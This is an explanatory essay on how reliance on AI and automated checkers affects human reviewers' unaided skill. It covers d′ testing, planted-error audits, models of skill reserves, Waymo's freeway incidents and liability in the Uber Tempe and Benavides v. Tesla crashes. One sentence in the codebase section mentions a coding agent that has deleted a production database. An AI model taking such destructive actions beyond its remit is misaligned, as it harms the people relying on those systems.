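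Even unaided results can mislead if they come from ordinary work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises objections to the Polish colonoscopy study, which found that doctors working without AI detected fewer adenomas after AI was introduced than before. The patients differed between the two periods, and the study did not report how long doctors examined the bowel while withdrawing the scope. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. A test with comparable cases and known answers would avoid the problem of different patients.

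### The cost of removing a tool is not a loss of skill

Trattner defines two quantities that are easy to confuse. The "Epistemic Transfer Effect" is how much earlier practice with AI changes later unaided performance, compared with spending the practice time another way. The "Tool-Removal Cost" is the gap between people's current performance with the tool and without it.

Experiments that take AI away from students measure something close to the transfer effect. For fact-checking, Trattner proposes waiting one or two weeks and then testing people on new claims, so that they can't rely on remembering the answers. To measure the removal cost, researchers would let people practise with AI and then randomly choose when it is available for further claims.

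The drop in performance when automation is removed does little to show whether anyone has lost skill. The table gives invented figures for the share of errors that two code-checking teams find at the same rate of false alarms.

| Invented example | Unaided, before the tool | Unaided, a year later | With the tool, a year later | Removal cost | Fall in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60% | 60% | 85% | 25 points | None |
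| Team B | 60% | 45% | 55% | 10 points | 15 points |

Team A performs much better with its tool than without it, but it is as good without the tool as it ever was. Team B has become worse at working without its tool, yet its performance would drop less if the tool were removed, because the tool adds little. Buying team B a better tool would make that drop larger without changing anyone's skill.

The size of the transfer effect depends on which group the AI users are compared with. In a hypothetical example of Trattner's, people later judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. The AI users score ten points higher than people who didn't practise, but no higher than those who practised unaided. These figures can't show whether a person's skill has declined, because that requires an earlier score on a comparable test. Beginners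 have no such score, so for them the useful comparison is with another group.

Trattner also describes a real study that could not measure either quantity cleanly. It randomly assigned 552 US adults to check health claims with one of two AI interfaces or by consulting sources. In a test straight after practice, the AI users had help with the first four claims but not the last four. Without help, their accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% with one interface and from 92.1% to 64.3% with the other. Because the assisted claims always came first, tiredness or extra practice could have changed the gap. About eight days later, 474 participants judged new claims without AI, and the two AI groups did not clearly differ. Every group had practised, so the study couldn't show whether anyone had learned or lost anything.

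*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* found no study that linked, on a meaningful scale, records of people's use of general-purpose AI assistants to the same people's later unaided performance.

### Planting errors in sound work

Gan and Gan propose a test that directly measures how well reviewers catch errors without their checker, an automated tool that looks for errors alongside them. An organisation first decides which errors its reviewers must catch, how quickly, and what information they would still have if the checker failed. It then gives them new cases whose correct answers it has established independently. If real errors are too rare, it can plant known errors in otherwise verified work. The reviewers judge some cases with the checker and others without it.

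Many airports test baggage screeners during routine work by adding images of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real baggage. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few of them must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022). At the airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items. But 51 screeners rated a sample of the images and judged that about a third showed a badly placed item or an unrealistic scenario. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will overstate how well they would find a real weapon.

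The 88% figure also leaves out false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would find every weapon, just as a developer who rejected every change would catch every bug.

### What d′ measures

The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", takes both kinds of mistake into account. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that they flag:

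d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

The idea is that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound cases form a bell curve, and impressions of faulty cases form another at a higher level of suspicion. The reviewer flags everything above some threshold. The distance between the two peaks is d′, so someone who can't tell faulty from sound work has a d′ of 0.

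The hit rate can change a lot without any change in skill. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 who flags 5% of sound work finds 50% of errors. If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious and flags 20% of sound work, they find 79%.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does the same, and notes that a badly designed interface or too little time can also keep people from detecting a problem. A fair test therefore gives reviewers the same interface and the same amount of time they would have at work.

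### How far a team is from its target

Suppose an organisation wants reviewers working without the checker to find 90% of errors while flagging 5% of sound work. Gan and Gan calculate that this requires a d′ of 2.926 (1.645 + 1.282, with the difference in the last digit due to rounding).

They then square d′, because in their model the squared values for independent sources of evidence add up. The squared target is 8.56. People with no training in the task supply 0.25, enough to find about 13% of errors, so the reviewers' skill has to supply the remaining 8.31.

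The hypothetical team in their example finds 50% of errors without the checker.

| At a 5% false-alarm rate | d′ | d′ squared | Supplied by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: find 90% unaided | 2.926 | 8.56 | 8.31 |
| Team: finds 50% unaided | 1.645 | 2.71 | 2.46 |

On this scale, the target requires about 3.4 times as much skill as the team has, though not necessarily 3.4 times as much training. With its checker, the same team finds 91% of errors, so a manager who saw only that result would think the team had met the target. These figures don't show whether the organisation should pay for so much unaided skill.

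This calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is not always true. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked airport screeners to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 who became stricter, the hit rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, but an index that allows for unequal curves hardly changed, so the screeners had probably become more suspicious rather than less skilled. Comparing d′ between tests with similar false-alarm rates is therefore safer, as is asking reviewers how confident they are in each answer and using the alternative index.

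Perfect scores also need a correction, because z(100%) is infinite. One common rule treats 50 hits out of 50 as 99%.

### Deference and silent failure

Testing the checker alone on the same cases shows how well people use it. In Gan and Gan's example, the checker's d′ squared is 6.25 and the unaided team's is 2.71. The sum is 8.96, which corresponds to finding 91% of errors. If the team found only 84% with the checker, its d′ squared would be about 7, almost 2 below that total.

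When reviewers and an automated checker together do less well than their separate results suggest, the reviewers may be deferring to the checker on cases they would have judged correctly alone. Or they may have noticed the same clues as the checker, and so learned little from its advice. Faults that the checker misses can help separate these explanations. If reviewers usually find such faults alone but overlook them after the checker has passed the work, they are deferring. A checker that reports only pass or fail may also help less than expected, because it doesn't show reviewers how doubtful a case was.

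*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that people who compared faces with an automated system's help were, on average, less accurate than the system alone. Those who trusted the system benefited more from it but also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found that an automated aid improved detection among novices but not among certified screeners. An organisation therefore needs to test an automated aid with the people who will use it.

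A checker can also stop working properly without anyone noticing. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, and a developer who sees no warnings may conclude that the code has no faults. If the organisation regularly tests the checker on new cases from current work, a drop in its d′ will reveal the problem.

### How many cases a test needs

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the team's d′ is about 0.25. (The standard error is the typical size of the difference between a test result and the true value.) A team that found 50 of 100 errors could easily have found 45 or 55, which would change z by about 0.13. Five false alarms could as easily have been three or seven, which would change z by about 0.2, because z changes quickly near the ends of the scale. Together these give the following:

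√(0.125² + 0.211²) ≈ 0.25

The true d′ could plausibly be about two standard errors above or below the result. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team's true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, and using 400 of them would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

Even the smaller test can distinguish this team from one that meets the 90% target, but its 200 cases would take more than 33 hours if each took ten minutes. Ten reviewers could share them, although the result would then measure the team's performance, not any one reviewer's.

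Repeated tests can show how fast skill fades. Suppose the team does no unaided work or training between two tests, and its skill falls from 2.46 to 2.09. It has kept 85% of its skill. Usually people get some practice in between, so Gan and Gan use a simple equation:

skill now = survival rate × skill at the last test + gain from practice and training

An organisation can estimate the survival rate from repeated scores and records of what its staff practised, but those records may not exist. In 2016, US government auditors found that the aviation regulator was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, three years after it had encouraged airlines to let them do so.

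A fall from 2.46 to 2.09 is too small for one pair of tests to detect, because each score has a standard error of roughly 0.8. After four such periods, skill would have fallen to 1.28, but even that drop would barely exceed its standard error of about 1. To measure the rate of loss, an organisation needs many more cases, longer intervals or results from many teams.

Chance can also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. A team with a lucky first score will probably do worse next time even if its skill hasn't changed. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one to adjust for chance errors in the other.

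### Errors that people are not expecting

People who know they are taking a test look harder for errors. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%.

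Half the cases in the laboratory contained cancer, compared with about 1% in normal work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons of rare and common targets. People were much more reluctant to report rare targets, but their d′ did not reliably change. An announced test that contains many errors will therefore overstate the hit rate at work, while d′ should be a better guide. In the mammogram results, d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in normal work. With only 50 cancers, that gap could be due to chance.

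Using both kinds of test could help distinguish lost skill from the loss of motivation and focus that the colonoscopy researchers suspected. If doctors do as well as before in an announced test without AI but miss more planted cases in their normal unaided work, they still have the skill but are not using it. If they do worse in both, they have probably lost some of the skill. Both tests need a baseline from before the AI was introduced, because people do better in announced tests anyway.

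Hidden tests produce results slowly, however. Each radiologist saw only about eight of the planted mammograms, so the results described the practice as a whole rather than individual radiologists. The organisation also has to stop planted errors from causing harm. When a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the hospital told them it was planted. A software team would have to remove every planted bug before release, including those its reviewers missed.

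### Equivalent tests for drivers and students

Drivers could be tested in a simulator where the automated car handles some situations correctly and is about to mishandle others, for example by failing to detect a stopped vehicle. Stepping in before a collision becomes unavoidable would count as a hit, and stepping in when the car was driving correctly would count as a false alarm. The same people would also drive manually past similar hazards to measure their unaided skill.

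A test of whether drivers have kept their skills has to use hazards that a skilled driver could avoid. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when automation switched off without warning. That result is weak evidence of lost skill unless people driving by hand can cope with the same situation. The hazards also have to be rare, because a driver who meets 100 in an afternoon will be unusually alert. Researchers could show short clips of traffic instead, but those test only whether people notice hazards, not whether they can brake or steer around them.

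To test students, a teacher could collect short AI-written passages or worked solutions from the course, plant an error in half of them, and ask students to judge some without AI and others with it. The power engineering exercise in *VArsity* was similar, but it gave students only a faulty solution, so it could not measure how often they would reject a sound one. The teacher could compare the results with those of a class that had practised without AI, then use an oral defence to check whether students can explain the errors they found.

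None of these scores measures speed. A driver who recognises every hazard two seconds too late could have an excellent d′, so the tester should count late answers as misses and record response times. Noticing an error is only the first part of supervision, and many of the airline pilots noticed instrument faults that they could not diagnose. A test for developers should therefore require them to trace and repair the faults they find, with a separate mark for each step.

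It is harder to test whether people can catch unfamiliar errors, because a test that reuses familiar errors will overestimate how well they cope with new ones. Under normal instructions, Sterchi and colleagues' screeners found 79% of the items they knew from training but only 58% of new ones, with the same false-alarm rate.

Tests with planted errors are also limited to errors the tester has thought of. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test containing only inserted mistakes could not reveal this weakness. Organisations can make their tests more varied by adding real errors that reviewers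 missed but someone later discovered.

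## How much human skill is worth keeping?

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how much it improves results while the machine works and how much harm it prevents when the machine fails. Practice takes time away from other work, and some machines are already better than the people who supervise them. A test can show how many errors a team finds without its automated checker, but not whether the organisation should pay for the team to find more.

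### When a human check makes results worse

People can reduce accuracy by overriding a system that is more accurate than they are. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. Those who saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time were right only 76% of the time, much less often than if they had accepted every prediction.

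Many other experiments have found the same. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the 2024 meta-analysis found that pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better than the better partner when that was the human, but 0.54 worse when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%.

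Most experiments in the 2024 analysis used older and simpler AI, and their results varied widely. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study of medical diagnosis in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for doctors using it and 74% for doctors without it.

As an AI becomes more accurate, its reviewer must also become more accurate to correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer overrules half of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. The reviewer corrects 25 errors but introduces about 48. If the AI improves to 995 correct answers, the same reviewer corrects two or three errors and introduces about 50.

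Human checks can add errors when the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's. A developer who wrongly rejects a sound change usually sends it back, which takes time but doesn't necessarily add an error. The gains when the human was the stronger partner suggest that training could make some harmful checks useful.

On many tasks, though, a person may have little to add. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so always knowing which of them to believe would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The researchers' method, which chose between the two answers based on how confident the person and the AI each were, gained 0.4 points.

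A supervisor who can't help may also make a flawed system look safe. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a review by Green (2022) of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide this oversight, and that the policies create a false sense of security.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They are Level 4 vehicles, which means under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision.

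Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, a difference of 841 crashes. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The company adjusted the human figure for where its cars drive and for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

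An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, although the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured, and that the study included no freeway driving, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways.

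On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a freeway construction zone near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back freeway traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

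Earlier fixes had not solved the problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In early November it changed where its cars could operate so that they would meet fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes, bringing the total since the start of October to 11, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo issued a recall but was still working on the remedy on 20 November (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

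These failures show that a system with an excellent average can keep failing in one kind of situation. They are consistent with the crash figures, which compare the cars with people on city streets. An attentive driver would probably have noticed the cones, but the two fatal BlueCruise crashes show that a person supervising a car can miss even a stationary vehicle straight ahead.

Waymo's record is good evidence that a car designed to drive alone can do without a human driver on streets where it has already driven safely. The record can't show whether a supervisor would make the cars safer or less safe, because it compares them with ordinary cars driven by people, not with supervised Waymo cars. It also doesn't mean that the driver of a Level 2 car can stop watching the road. Waymo still puts trained specialists behind the wheel when it tests on freeways.

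### Machine-checked proofs, code review and obsolete skills

The case for dropping a human check is clearest in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Once a proof has passed, a person who rereads the steps adds almost nothing.

People still have to make sure that the theorem the computer checks is the one they meant to prove. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that experts first had to translate the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into formal language for two Google DeepMind systems, which reached silver-medal standard. A mistranslation could have led the computer to accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians can therefore stop checking proofs line by line, but they still need to be able to read definitions and theorems critically.

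Automated code review is much weaker, because there is rarely a complete formal statement of what a program should do. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents. Such a tool can take over checking for the errors it reliably finds, such as a word that changed while someone was moving a block of code, but people still have to find the rest.

Some skills can be let go. Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and few people miss being able to work out a square root on paper. Using a tool doesn't always weaken skills, either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that generative AI may differ because it takes over the thinking as well as the arithmetic.

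A skill is safe to lose if the tool practically never fails, or if a failure does little harm before someone can fix it. Most automated checkers don't yet meet the first condition, so the question is how much skill to keep for when they fail.

### Why a better checker leaves a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation must find errors in its work. It has three sources of evidence: simple checks that anyone can do, an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and the skill of its reviewers. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. In each period, the organisation chooses how much to pay, weighing that cost against the harm from errors it would otherwise miss.

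The evidence from the three sources adds up, but additional evidence helps less as the total grows. The model's formula gives the gain from one more unit of skill (measured in squared d′, the scale used for detection) for the hypothetical team that finds half of all errors unaided. All the figures assume that the team flags 5% of sound work.

| Checker | Errors found per 1,000 | Extra errors found with one more unit of skill |
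|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 110 |
| Weakest | 720 | 67 |
| Middle | 911 | 23 |
| Best | 996 | 1 |

With the best checker, an expensive month of training might help staff catch one more error in a thousand. The same training would help them catch 110 more if the checker were down, but the organisation expects the checker to be working most of the time. The organisation therefore spends less on skill, even if it bears the whole cost of every error it misses.

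Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has gone a long time without a failure and has settled on the amount of practice that minimises its total expected cost.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
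| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses fewer than one error in a hundred while the checker works, and almost four in five when the checker first fails. People with no specialised training would find 12.6% of errors, so very little expertise is left. The organisation starts rebuilding expertise at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

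It may still have made a reasonable choice. Averaged over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% and the other organisation misses 23.0%.

All these percentages come from a simulation, and Gan and Gan chose its settings to illustrate the argument, not to match any real workplace. Skill fades by 15% a period, and a period has no fixed length. The checker is down a fifth of the time, in outages that average about eight periods, and provides no evidence during them. New training starts to help in the next period. The drop could be much smaller if skill decayed more slowly or practice took fewer resources. If a team's unaided detection held steady for years after it stopped practising, there would be little reason to worry about its reserve of skill.

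The result also assumes that the checker substitutes for skill. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, for instance by pointing to a suspicious pattern that only a specialist can interpret, and improving such a tool could give an organisation reason to train more. Even in the model, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other if reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag no more than a small share of sound work, below about 2.3%. This stops once the checker can find half the errors without specialist help.

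The model assumes that people combine their own evidence with the checker's as well as possible, so extra skill never does harm. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on human-AI pairs, because real reviewers often overrule a better system when it is right. If they do, their skill is worth even less than the model implies while the checker works, and organisations will be more tempted to stop paying for it. The skill is still worth just as much when the checker fails. An organisation could therefore let the checker decide live cases and have its reviewers practise separately on cases with known answers.

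### How large the reserve has to be

Retraining people after the checker fails does not protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet their target, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes effect only four periods after the failure. They must then make four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have.

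| Periods since the checker failed | Skill if they start at 1 | Skill if they start at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A team that starts at exactly the required level falls short after one period. To have 1 left after three rounds of loss, it must start with

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or about 37% more than the requirement. In general, the starting level is the requirement divided by the survival rate (the share of skill left after one period), raised to the power of the delay minus one. With a delay of eight periods instead of four, the team would need 1/0.9⁷, or 2.09.

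A team needs 8.31 units of skill to find 90% of errors unaided while flagging 5% of sound work. If it had exactly that much when the checker failed, it would have 6.06 units three periods later and would find about 81% of errors. To keep finding at least 90% over those three periods, it would have to start with 11.4 units.

The calculation assumes that nobody gains skill during the delay. Trainees who were already due to qualify reduce the reserve a team needs. If they add 0.1 each period in the example above, a team that starts at 1 stays at 1. Reviewers may also regain skill by checking work by hand while the checker is down, and a team has to cover a short interruption only while it lasts. Gan and Gan suggest estimating the delay from how long trainees take to become competent. This is a cautious estimate because trainees may be useful sooner.

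### Lowest cost and a guaranteed minimum

An organisation that minimises expected cost gives less weight to less likely failures. If the checker has a 1% chance of being down next month, the errors that reviewers would miss without it count for a hundredth of their full cost. But a guarantee that reviewers will always find at least half the errors has to hold whenever the checker fails, however unlikely that is. Reviewers may therefore need more skill to meet the guarantee than they would have under the cheapest plan.

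In the simulation, guaranteeing 50% detection adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, the guarantee adds about 15%, but the total cost is still about a third lower than with the middle checker. These comparisons start all the organisations with the same amount of skill. An organisation that buys a better checker could therefore use part of the savings to keep its reviewers in practice and still spend less overall.

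With a guarantee, an organisation also doesn't have to estimate how often a rare failure will happen and how long it will last, which its own records may not show. Average uptime isn't enough, because it doesn't show how long each failure lasts. A checker that is down for one hour in every five has the same average as one that is down for one year in every five, but only the second is down long enough for people to retrain.

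How much skill to guarantee depends on how much harm is tolerable, which is a judgement that can't be calculated from the model. An organisation that bears only part of the harm may choose to keep too little skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps enough skill to find 23% of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50%.

Reviewers can make up for some missing skill by being more suspicious. If the organisation with the best checker flags 20% of sound work during a failure instead of 5%, it finds 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. A 90% target then takes 4.26 units of skill instead of 8.31. But reviewers also hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound pieces of work instead of 50. That may be acceptable for a few days, especially if the work can wait.

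### When no reserve is necessary

According to Gan and Gan, an organisation can keep little or no human skill in reserve if another check is good enough, the work can safely stop, or outside experts can arrive before the next important decision.

By their formula, if an organisation had a backup checker as good as the middle checker, its reviewers would need only about 2.1 units of skill to find 90% of errors, instead of 8.31. The hypothetical team that finds half of all errors alone would have enough skill. With a backup as good as the best checker, the organisation would meet the target even if its reviewers had no specialist skill.

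This works only if the two checkers don't make the same mistakes. A second checker that relies on the same incorrect reference document as the first adds little, whether it is an AI model or a person.

Stopping is safe only if somebody or something notices the problem in time. A service can't shut down in response to a failure it hasn't detected, and outside experts can't help if nobody calls them. The experts also need to know the system, since a good engineer may take days to understand an unfamiliar one.

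### The car, the codebase and the classroom

A robotaxi passenger needs no driving skill. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the company stopped freeway rides but continued those on city streets. That was workable for the service as a whole, but stopping a single car at freeway speed is harder because halting in a live lane can be dangerous. Infobae notes that remote staff help when a car meets an ambiguous situation, but can't always respond to sudden changes on fast roads. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not alert them. Until the cars can recognise such closures reliably, keeping them off freeways or putting a trained person at the wheel makes more sense than relying on remote help.

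The driver of a Level 2 car, by contrast, must have all the necessary skill, and be watching, when the system fails, because no outside expert can arrive in two seconds and later training can't help in the current emergency. Drivers can brake early if in doubt, although braking hard for nothing may cause a crash behind them. At Level 3, drivers would need much less skill and attention if the car could always bring itself to a safe stop when they didn't respond, so a reliable automatic stop is a better investment than frequent refresher lessons for every owner.

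Much of the work on a codebase can wait. If the automated reviewer goes down on a Friday, a team can hold back new features until Monday with little harm, so it needs hardly any reserve for them. It can't always delay a repair to a payment system that is charging customers twice, or a patch for a flaw that attackers are already using. Holding back code also doesn't help if a coding agent has already deleted a production database. The reserve should cover the systems that have to keep running and the faults someone may have to fix within hours. For these, the team could plan to accept more false alarms during an outage. Its backup shouldn't depend on the same AI model as its main checker, and the team shouldn't count tests written by the coding agent as independent evidence.

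An error in a student's report seldom does immediate harm, because the teacher can catch it and the student can correct it later. If the only aim were to hand in accurate reports, students would need almost no reserve of skill. But the main aim is learning, and the model doesn't cover which skills an educated person should have. A school can reasonably stop teaching a routine calculation that tools do reliably, while still teaching the reasoning students need to tell whether an answer makes sense.

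Schools also supply the people other organisations rely on to rebuild their skill. A company with graduates already in training can keep a smaller reserve of skill than one that has to start from nothing. If a competent reviewer took ten years to train, and a company with nobody in training lost 10% of its skill each year, it would have to start with 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.6, times the skill it needed.

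## Who answers for a failure the supervisor could not have prevented?

An organisation that has let its staff lose their skills can still name one of them as responsible for its automated system. If the system then fails in a way this person could not have caught, the blame may fall on them, their employer or the system's maker. Rules for cars, other AI systems and written work divide the blame differently, and few of them depend on whether the supervisor still had the skill to intervene.

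### Who is driving?

At Level 2, the driver remains responsible for the driving, even when the system makes a mistake. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a different rule for cars the government has authorised to drive themselves. While such a car is driving itself, a person in position to take control is its "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way it drives (*Criminal liability for vehicle use*, 2024).

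The protection depends on what happens after a takeover request, which starts a "transition period". The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) obliges the government to set requirements that make this period long enough, as far as reasonably practicable, for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if the person never responds.

| What happens | Is the person protected from prosecution for the driving? |
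|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The car breaks a traffic law during the transition period, while still driving itself | Yes |
| The period ends without a response, and the car then breaks a traffic law | No, unless the car failed in its duty to cope safely with a missing response |
| The person takes over, and an offence results from something the car did earlier | Yes, unless their own driving after the takeover was also to blame |

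In the last case, the court compares the person with "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". Those circumstances presumably include a sudden handover, so someone who takes the wheel a second before an unavoidable collision should be safe from conviction. But the standard makes no obvious allowance for lack of practice. A driver who had time to avoid a collision, but failed because they had hardly driven by hand for three years, could be convicted.

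The Act doesn't require anyone to keep up their driving skills. The UK government's 2026 draft safety principles for these cars also leave out the handover, which other parts of the rules will have to cover. The law firm CMS expects the Act to take full effect only in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly courts will judge a poor takeover.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake, but was looking down until about a second before the impact. Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television talent show. Vasquez's lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another phone.

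The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her, never identified her as a pedestrian and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

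The board also held that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing the risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Other contributing factors the board cited included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

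Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez could have prevented this death, at least in the sense that she had the time and presumably the skill to brake. Watching the road was also her whole job. But after decades of research on vigilance, Uber could have expected that some safety driver would eventually stop paying attention. Uber, unlike Vasquez, had the power to put a second person in the car, and it put two people in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018.

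### Benavides v. Tesla

A later case divided the blame for a crash in a privately owned car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV with Dillon Angulo, died.

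McGee settled with the victims' side. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, in what CBT News describes as the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The plaintiffs argued that the car should have been designed to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, to check with a camera that the driver was paying attention, and to brake for hazards outside the lane. Under one of Florida's two tests for a defective product, plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. As research makes it better known that drivers stop watching, it becomes harder for a carmaker to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this.

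Business groups argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame. They point out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it. In their view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety feature at all and will discourage other companies from doing so.

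The victims' side answered that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

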